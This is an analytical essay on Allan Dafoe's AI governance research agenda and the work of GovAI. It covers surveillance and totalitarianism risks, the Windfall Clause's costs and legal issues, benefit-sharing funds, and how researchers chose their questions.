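The main objection is that a system able to prevent every catastrophe could itself become one. Bostrom quotes a warning by Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would eventually tempt someone to misuse them. Bostrom calls a surveillance system that governments build and leave on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because the government could forbid experiments that might show people a better way to live.

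Robust totalitarianism is also one of the agenda's four catastrophic risks, so a measure against one risk can increase another. Nobody has good estimates of the chance of devastation or of permanent tyranny, but if surveillance cut the first from 10% to 2% and raised the second from 1% to 10%, for example, their sum would rise from 11% to 12%.

Bostrom replies that building such a system takes years, while a black ball might leave only days to respond. Starting carefully in calm times could also prevent a worse project from being started in a panic. But the careful designers would not stay in charge forever, and Sanchez's warning is about the people who would control the cameras after them.

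Dafoe wants institutions that resist both totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority. He lists safeguards that countries already use: free and fair elections, protected political expression, the rule of law with independent courts, divided power, limits on the state, constitutional rights and federalism. Several depend on citizens being able to organize against their rulers, which total surveillance would make very difficult. A world government would also have no foreign critics and no neighboring country for dissidents to flee to.

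Technical design can add some protection. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before a surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. GovAI's 2020 annual report includes a paper on this idea by Andrew Trask, Garfinkel, Dafoe and others, who argue that the trade-off between using data and keeping it private is less fundamental than it often appears.

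The number of bodies that must consent affects security and autonomy in opposite ways. Suppose five bodies hold the power to shut down AI projects. Each has a 20% chance of falling under a tyrant's control and would approve a justified shutdown 90% of the time.

| Voting rule | Chance that a tyrant controls enough votes | Chance that a justified shutdown passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 59% |
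| Any three must agree | 5.8% | 99% |

These figures assume that the bodies fail independently. A ruler who appointed the members of all five would defeat either rule, so how members are appointed matters at least as much as how many votes are required.

### A vision simple enough to repeat

Dafoe makes the positive vision of cooperation a separate third task because no model of ideal government is likely to be simple. He thinks the gains from safe AI and the losses from unsafe AI are so large that it is "foolish to squabble over relative gains". In a footnote, he suggests the name "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

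Even a selfish country can gain more by cooperating than by racing. Suppose that safe AI would create 100 units of wealth. A country that races gets 60 of them if AI turns out safe, but racing lowers the chance of that to 50%. A country that cooperates gets only 40, but with a 90% chance. Racing therefore yields an average of 30 units, compared with 36 for cooperating.

The country might still race if it feared what a rival with 60 units could do to it. The prospect of shared abundance does not address that fear, and neither does a promise to share if the winner can later break it. The first cohort's most concrete proposal is meant to make such a promise binding.

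### How the Windfall Clause works

The Windfall Clause, which Dafoe listed under policy in 2019, is a proposed contract in which an AI company promises to share extreme profits before it has earned them. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. They measure profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of all countries, so that economic growth doesn't turn ordinary profits into a windfall, and they set the threshold at about 1%.

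Their illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The table applies them to their example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
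| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profits that year. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

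A promise of this size is cheap to make if the windfall is unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning such profits from 2060 onward and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount future payments by 10% a year and get an expected cost in 2019 of $649 million. They compare this with the roughly $414 million in cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor, gave away in 2015.

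Their calculation multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, but a 10% discount rate means dividing by 1.1. The corrected cost is about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations. That is still modest for a large company, particularly since it covers all future payments and Gilead's figure covers a single year.

The assumptions affect the cost estimate more than the slip does. With a 10% chance of success, the cost would rise to almost $11 billion. If the same payments began in 2030 instead of 2060, even a 1% chance would cost about $19 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason, and every year of rapid AI progress makes the promise more expensive for the companies that matter most.

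### Whether a company may sign and whether it must pay

O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether directors, who have to act in their company's interests, could legally give away hundreds of billions of dollars. They concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there generally defer to directors' business judgment and allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size because goodwill can benefit the company. The courts use the limit on tax deductions for donations, which is 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable.

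A large windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year, so the options were probably reasonable when Facebook issued them, even though they would look absurd in hindsight.

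The argument seems sound, though it gets weaker as a windfall approaches, because directors who expected enormous profits within five years could not call the promise cheap.

Collecting the money raises another legal problem. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, warns that a court might award damages for a broken promise instead of ordering the company to keep it. The post recommends a contract that names performance as the main remedy. It also suggests that companies promise a unique class of shares, since courts are more willing to order delivery of something money can't replace.

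### Objections to the clause

Many people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes have more democratic legitimacy, and they don't want the clause to replace them. But they argue that a voluntary promise needs only a company's consent, and that the clause could pay people anywhere, while national taxes mostly benefit the taxing country's citizens. The second point is stronger, because countries without AI companies can't tax them.

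Companies might also try to escape the contract by moving profits to a subsidiary or selling their AI. The contract could cover subsidiaries and count the sale price as profit. But a company that powerful might still defeat or corrupt the courts, however well the contract is drafted.

The effect on competition is harder to predict. Investors may prefer companies that have made no such promise, which would put those that have at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying in shares so that companies can still offer new investors a prior claim on profits, but they concede that the project may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) is more optimistic. It adds the clause to a model of competition over transformative AI and finds that companies often gain by joining, especially when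 the competition is more dangerous. This fits the earlier race models, in which disaster is less likely when losing is less painful.

The company with the best prospects still has the most to lose by signing, and if only the likely losers sign, the clause would distribute nothing. The clause would also leave the technology in private hands. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and say they address who should *benefit* from advanced AI, leaving aside who should control it. The clause therefore does little to answer the agenda's larger question about power.

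### Benefit sharing by 2026

The clause has had more influence as an idea than as a contract. GovAI reports that it inspired the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats it as a middle way of distributing AI profits, and argues that they should also be shared because generative AI draws its value from centuries of human work.

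Others have tried to design the fund that would receive the money. The Future of Life Institute describes a Windfall Trust that would belong to all of humanity and give everyone born on Earth a share. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, it would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income. Split equally among 10 billion people, the $488 billion in the example would come to about $49 each per year, but if it went only to the poorest 500 million, they would receive $976 each.

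American politics has since moved toward national funds. According to *Wind of Change*, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. AI companies would voluntarily donate shares to the fund, which would pay dividends to American citizens. Anthropic had earlier suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. On 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create an American AI sovereign wealth fund.

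These plans are easier to enact than a global trust because a government already exists to run them. But a fund that pays only Americans gives nobody in China or Nigeria a reason to welcome an American company's success, so it lacks the clause's main advantage over taxation.

Researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative have kept the international aim and extended it beyond money. Their *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* combines redistributing economic gains with transferring technology and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two can conflict, since a model that helps a country's laboratories develop vaccines may also help someone make a pathogen. Deciding which systems to share therefore means dealing with the tension Dafoe describes between security and autonomy.

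### Why the cluster stayed small

Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster. He did not explain why, but it may be because nobody can answer its questions in advance. He conceded that advanced AI could change the problem so much that older insights would become less relevant, and people in 2018 could hardly know what they would value in a world with superintelligence.

This explains the slow progress on values better than the slow progress on institutions. Researchers could compare voting rules for an inspectorate, or ask how an AI company's board could resist capture by its chief executive, without foreseeing superintelligence. O'Keefe and colleagues made progress by choosing one promise and asking what it would cost and whether it was legal.

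The other possible reason is a lack of the right people. Dafoe noted that political scientists and political theorists had long studied constitutions and the design of government, and he urged the field to learn from them and recruit them instead of "trying to reinvent good governance". GovAI's annual reports for 2018 and 2020 list no study of constitutions or voting rules. The two visiting senior researchers who joined in 2020, Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, worked with Dafoe on war and peace. GovAI did know where to find expertise in institutional design, since it hosted a webinar with the legal scholar Noah Feldman on the design of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions.

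A shortage of theorists can't fully explain Dafoe's remark, since in 2018 the program had only five full-time researchers and was short of nearly every kind of researcher. The shortage better explains why the cluster remained small two years later, when the core team had grown to nine but still lacked people trained to answer the questions about institutions.

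## How researchers chose their questions and whether the agenda guided them

A team of five can't answer every question in a fifty-page list, so its members have to choose. At the end of the agenda's overview, Dafoe advises researchers to favor questions that seem important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own abilities and interests.

### The rule for choosing

Dafoe explains the first three tests:

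- *Important* questions are likely to uncover or settle a crucial consideration, meaning a point that could overturn a whole plan, or they directly inform an urgent policy decision.
- *Tractable* questions come with a promising, well-defined research strategy, or researchers can study them in isolation or reduce them to facts that someone can check.
- *Neglected* questions don't directly and exclusively add to anyone's profit or power, and they fall outside the usual subjects of established research communities.

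He ends with a simpler rule of thumb, which is to begin with whatever questions "most grab you, and start furiously working".

Two of the agenda's questions show how the rule works. The first is what the public thinks about AI. Researchers can answer it with a survey, without waiting for other research, and GovAI was already working with Baobao Zhang, who knew how to run one. The second is how to build a world government that no tyrant can capture. This may matter more and is at least as neglected, but a researcher would struggle to say what a finished answer would look like.

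If everyone in a group follows the rule, they will tend to avoid the same hard questions. Comparative advantage corrects for this only if someone in the group finds those questions easier than the others do. GovAI had few people trained in designing institutions, so the rule probably helped keep its work on ideal governance small.

### Entangled questions

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) doubted that there were enough tractable questions to go around. He had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year. He thought the field's biggest questions, such as how to moderate an arms race or how open research should be, were so entangled and poorly defined that even extremely talented people would struggle to contribute right away.

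The field first needed what Flynn called "disentanglement research", which sorts out the concepts and questions in a subject that has no settled ones. Flynn considered Bostrom excellent at it but couldn't explain how Bostrom did it, and compared this to admiring a great novel without being able to write one. The ability seemed rare, and the only good sign of it was past success. Flynn's best advice to beginners was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

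His colleagues Ben Garfinkel and Jade Leung were more specific. Garfinkel gave the example of what the transition to advanced AI will look like. It could be steady and piecemeal, as industrial progress was, come as a sudden jump, or resemble neither. A good set of scenarios would let people say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Leung suggested breaking one possible future down into hypotheses that don't overlap and together cover every case.

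Flynn expected one success in disentanglement research to create work for dozens or hundreds of other people. Some reviewers of his draft questioned how central disentanglement was. They disagreed about how many well-defined questions were left to answer and how much the answers would help. The first cohort's work partly supports these reviewers, because Zhang and Dafoe could survey the public and Jeffrey Ding could measure China's AI industry before anyone had settled what the AI transition would look like.

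Flynn also thought most policy work should wait. He saw only three or four recommendations that governments could safely follow: fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and, more tentatively, pay for joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, who worked with GovAI and later joined OpenAI, warned that big new projects might leak information and politicize the issue. As an alternative, he mentioned subsidizing existing developers that allowed inspections. One reader objected that waiting would let people who cared less about public welfare get their policies adopted first and gain influence from it.

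This caution may explain why the agenda has no part on policy. Flynn quotes a draft by Dafoe with four clusters. The fourth, "AI policy", covered the policies for building the city in his analogy. Dafoe had removed it by August 2018, so he was restoring it when he listed policy in his 2019 slides. Flynn later marked his post as no longer endorsed.

### A list without a ranking

The published agenda did only some of the disentangling that Flynn wanted. An early reader complained online that most of its sections were just lists of interesting questions, though the lists seemed fairly comprehensive. The reader made an exception for the section on avoiding a race, which does more to break its subject into parts. The agenda's classes of safety difficulty deserve the same exception.

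Dafoe partly answered this complaint in advance by calling the lack of advice on priorities "a deliberate choice" in his preface. A single ranking might have led everyone to work on the top few questions. But that risk doesn't explain why so few of the questions come with a method. Someone who wants to study whether AI will strengthen authoritarian governments also needs to know which countries to compare and what to measure.

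GovAI's staff later offered more help of this kind in the online post *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (apc and markusanderljung, 2021), which collects their suggestions for junior researchers, including some concrete research approaches. Unlike Dafoe's agenda, Barnard and Robertson's *AI governance and strategy* focuses on the questions that seem most important to Barnard. It explains why each theme matters and describes past work on it. Barnard and Robertson put clarity ahead of completeness. Beginners will find such a list easier to use, but they also take on one person's blind spots.

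### What came before the agenda

Some of the work that seems to follow the agenda came before it. Machine learning researchers answered the first expert survey in 2016, and the paper reporting the results appeared in May 2017, two months before Dafoe finished his first draft of the agenda.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report by Brundage and many coauthors that GovAI largely prepared, also came out before version 1.0. It surveys potential security threats from people misusing AI. GovAI says more than 50 outlets covered it, including the BBC and *The New York Times*. Ding's report on China came out before August 2018 too.

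The agenda partly described what Dafoe's colleagues were doing. In the footnotes to its introduction alone, he cites three works by GovAI researchers: the expert survey, the paper on how offense and defense scale, and the paper on policy for superintelligent AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that almost a dozen people were already studying the problem while the agenda was still "in the works".

The reports on malicious use and China appeared after the agenda's first draft, and Dafoe's ideas were already circulating by then. The abstract of his January 2018 talk at CISAC lists almost the same challenges as the agenda's abstract, in the same order. His colleagues could have learned about his questions long before version 1.0, so its publication date rules out the agenda's influence on the expert survey but not Dafoe's influence on their work in early 2018.

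### Where the work fell

The table sorts 31 works into the agenda's clusters to show what GovAI's researchers did next. It covers the main reports and papers listed in GovAI's annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, along with the survey of machine learning researchers and the study of atomic energy, both from 2021. Each work appears once, in the year GovAI first listed it. The count excludes the agenda itself, opinion articles, reading lists and affiliates' separate publications.

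| Cluster | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | Expert survey; scaling of offense and defense | Data efficiency | Cooperative AI | 4 |
| AI politics | Malicious use; China's AI strategy | US public opinion; China's interests; control of earlier technologies; publishing and misuse; standards; stable agreements | Strategic assets; intellectual property; antitrust and national security; verifiable claims; survey of researchers; atomic energy | 14 |
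| AI ideal governance | Policy for superintelligence; vulnerable world; case for optimism | Centralized or fragmented governance | Structured transparency | 5 |
| Policy (no cluster in 2018) | – | Windfall clause | Impact statements for research papers | 2 |
| Outside the scheme | Vulnerability to existential risks | Near-term and long-term priorities | Women's suffrage and peace; two papers on coercion; tracing engineered pathogens | 6 |

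Some of these placements are debatable. The paper on data efficiency, for example, could also count as AI politics because it examines how AI that could learn from less data would affect market concentration, privacy and misuse. Moving a few works would still leave AI politics with a large lead.

The researchers gave the technical landscape a smaller share of their work than Dafoe gave it in the agenda. It fills 19 of the 37 pages he devotes to the three clusters, but only 4 of the 31 works belong to it. None of the 31 is mainly about what must be given up to make AI safe, which has its own chapter in the agenda. The closest was Garfinkel's examination of the classic arguments for AI risk, which he presented in a talk and a 2020 podcast interview. He thought the arguments often relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, though he still considered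 work on AI risk very valuable.

Researchers still wrote little about ideal governance after the agenda came out. GovAI had listed three of the five works on the topic by the end of 2018, and Flynn had linked to a version of one of them in September 2017. The study of centralized governance by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp came closest to institutional design. It uses the history of other international regimes to compare a single central organization for AI with a fragmented system. The work closest to Dafoe's positive visions was a chapter that Brundage wrote for the European Parliament, which argued for "conditional optimism" about AI.

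The works outside the scheme suggest how much the researchers' existing interests mattered. Dafoe himself coauthored the last four. One, *The Suffragist Peace*, argues that giving women the vote is essential to explaining why democracies rarely fight one another. It is part of the research on war he was doing before he turned to AI.

Recruitment may explain the pattern better than the agenda does. In 2017, Flynn listed the expertise the field needed most, including knowledge of China, international relations, forecasting, survey analysis and law. Many of the works in the table closely match that list. The institute looked for people with certain skills, and many of those it recruited later used those skills in their research.

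The fact that a paper fits one of the agenda's questions is weak evidence that the agenda influenced it, because Dafoe tried to include every question that might matter. Suppose a paper on AI governance has a 95% chance of fitting one of his questions if its author used the agenda, and a 90% chance otherwise. Someone who initially sees a 50% chance that the author used the agenda should raise that estimate to only about 51% after learning that the paper fits.

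### Citations and courses

Citations could provide better evidence if they showed that a researcher took a question from the agenda and tried to answer it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) instead cites Dafoe for his list of four sources of catastrophic risk. It divides up approaches to governance using a model by Gasser and Almeida, which arranges them in layers on top of the technology.

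Teachers also used the agenda selectively. For week 4, AGI Safety Fundamentals, a program of online courses, made an audio recording of only the "International Security" and "AI Ideal Governance" sections of Dafoe's agenda. The recording covers about 11 of the agenda's roughly 50 pages and omits the whole technical landscape. One older syllabus assigned pages 5 to 13, which contain the four risks, the definition of transformative AI, the city analogy and the rule for choosing questions, but not the detailed lists that follow.

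The agenda was still in use five years after it appeared. The reading list *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023) includes it shortly before a week of career advice. Such courses can lead to research. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, for instance, follows eight weeks of reading and discussion with a four-week project. But a course in autumn 2025 used Dafoe's later handbook chapter, which may be a better introduction for people who don't need a long list of questions.

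GovAI also trained people directly. Its first fellowship, in summer 2019, received more than 250 applications for 5 places. Many people wanted to do this research, but the shortage Flynn had described, of places and of supervisors for newcomers, was still severe.

### The value of research beyond its text

In his September 2020 essay, Dafoe gives a reason not to judge GovAI by its publications alone. He describes research as producing assets that later help someone make an important decision. In the *product model*, the main asset is a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model well, because everyone knows what the finished product is for. In the *field-building model*, most of the value comes from the people involved becoming more competent, gaining authority and connections, and recruiting and training junior researchers.

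Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written product. For example, he predicted that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on details nobody could foresee, as it had in the atomic negotiations of 1945 and 1946. But he thought people who had tried to write one would be better prepared to help when governments needed a plan.

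Dafoe gives no calculation for the 80%, and one would be hard to produce. The estimate is also convenient for the director of a research center, since a paper that nobody uses can still count as good training. He partly guards against this by advising researchers to concentrate on good written work anyway. He compares this approach to government grants for basic science, which go to the best research even though officials justify the spending by its side benefits, such as a pool of experts.

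The careers of the first cohort give his view some support. By the end of 2020, GovAI's affiliates included Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI, and Flynn, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. Brundage also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 and its staged release. He had led the report on malicious use a year earlier, so GovAI's thinking could plausibly have reached that decision through him, an influence that would not appear in a count of papers.

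In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, described how little the research had settled. After hundreds of hours discussing which intermediate goals to pursue (nearer aims that would make a good outcome more likely), he had found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce the risk to humanity's survival. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because more experienced people now had opinions.

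Muehlhauser also named the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative, including forecasts of AI timelines by OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, CSET's work on the semiconductor supply chain, and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*. None of the research he named was GovAI's. This is one reader's list, but he represented the field's most important funder and had commented on the agenda. He still found it hard to define projects that would clarify these goals if researchers outside his community did them, though one might have expected the agenda to define such projects.

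Muehlhauser cautioned that several people, including himself, had tried to clarify matters without much success. A commenter replied that hardly anyone had taken the basic steps, such as listing the plausible goals or running planning exercises for different futures. If the commenter was right, the field had spent too little time on the disentangling that Flynn asked for in 2017.

### Whether political scientists joined in

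Dafoe could also have influenced research by drawing in other political scientists. He presented the agenda to the international relations colloquium of Oxford's politics department on 18 October 2018, less than two months after publishing it. GovAI later brought in a few established scholars and published papers in political science journals.

Political science as a whole did not follow the agenda. Farrell (2025), in *AI as Governance*, writes that political scientists have had "remarkably little to say" about AI. He suggests that AI's technical complexity and debates about whether it will match or surpass human intelligence may discourage them. Dafoe opens the agenda with such a claim, predicting that AI will probably become superhuman at most important tasks this century. That opening appealed to people who already worried about superintelligence, but it may have put off the political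 scientists he also needed.

Farrell would have political scientists start instead with how AI changes markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which all turn complicated information into simpler forms that people can act on, such as prices, official categories and votes. AI also classifies information on a large scale, so they could also study whether it is becoming a system of governance itself.

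These topics overlap with the agenda's chapter on domestic politics, including its questions about surveillance. Farrell cites unpublished work by E. Yang, who finds that China's AI surveillance is poor at predicting political trouble without data from other sources, because citizens censor themselves and so hide the information the state most wants. He adds that such topics get much less research than their importance warrants. This is an expert's impression rather than a count of articles, but it suggests that GovAI won over individual scholars more than their discipline as a whole.

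### How later researchers divided the field

Maas had been affiliated with GovAI, and Dafoe had given him special thanks in the agenda. But his review of the field five years later, *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas 2023), replaces the agenda's three clusters with categories based on what research contributes to a decision. *Problem-clarifying* work covers the technology, who will probably build it, and the conditions for governing it. *Option-identifying* work covers who could influence the outcome and what tools they have, and *prescriptive* work proposes what they should do.

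For example, a researcher interested in limiting computing power might first estimate how much of it a dangerous system needs, which clarifies the problem, and then find out whether chip companies can track their products. Someone else could then draft a treaty. In Dafoe's scheme, the first task belongs to the technical landscape and the second mostly to politics. A draft treaty for immediate use has no obvious place, because the cluster for such work was removed before publication.

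Policy proposals therefore get much more room in Maas's review than in the agenda. The review covers the technical landscape in one subsection and principles for ideal governance in three bullet points. Maas notes that researchers have organized the literature on the problem better than the work on concrete proposals. He estimates that his review captures at most about 70% of the research on many of the questions it covers. He uses Dafoe's idea of assets that inform decisions as one of several accounts of how research has an effect, but that idea comes from the 2020 essay, not the agenda.

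*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) divides its narrower subject by the parts of an AI system that a regulator could act on: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and the setting in which people use the system. This division helps engineers who want to build something a regulator needs, such as a way to check what a data center is doing. It is less useful for studying why two countries distrust each other, and Dafoe's politics cluster still works well for that question.

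### What would show that the agenda caused the work

Showing that the agenda caused a study would require evidence that the researcher would otherwise have done something different. The best evidence would come from people who had no part in writing the agenda. That excludes much of the first cohort, since the people Dafoe thanks in it include Garfinkel, Leung, O'Keefe, Zhang, Zwetsloot and Maas. They may have given him some of the questions they later answered.

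Toby Shevlane is a better test case because he is not in the agenda's acknowledgements and joined GovAI in 2019, after the agenda was published. His paper with Dafoe on when publishing research helps attackers takes up the agenda's question about closing off research, but OpenAI's February 2019 decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 had also made that question urgent. The study of atomic energy matches the agenda even more closely, but Dafoe coauthored it and had already suggested the case in his slides of December 2017.

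In both cases, Dafoe's direct influence is a simpler explanation than the document's. He directed GovAI and wrote papers with many of its researchers, so they could have heard his questions in conversation. Similar questions also came up without him. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, at Cambridge, published their objection to the race narrative early enough for Dafoe to cite it in the agenda.

The agenda's own influence would be easiest to find among people who never worked with Allan Dafoe, who wrote it. GovAI's fellowship received 250 applications within a year of the agenda's publication, mostly from people it did not hire. If many applicants proposed projects on unusual questions from the agenda, such as the shape of the safety production function, and could say they first read about them there, that would be good evidence of its influence. Proposals on familiar subjects such as arms races would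 be weaker evidence, because applicants could have found those subjects in a newspaper.
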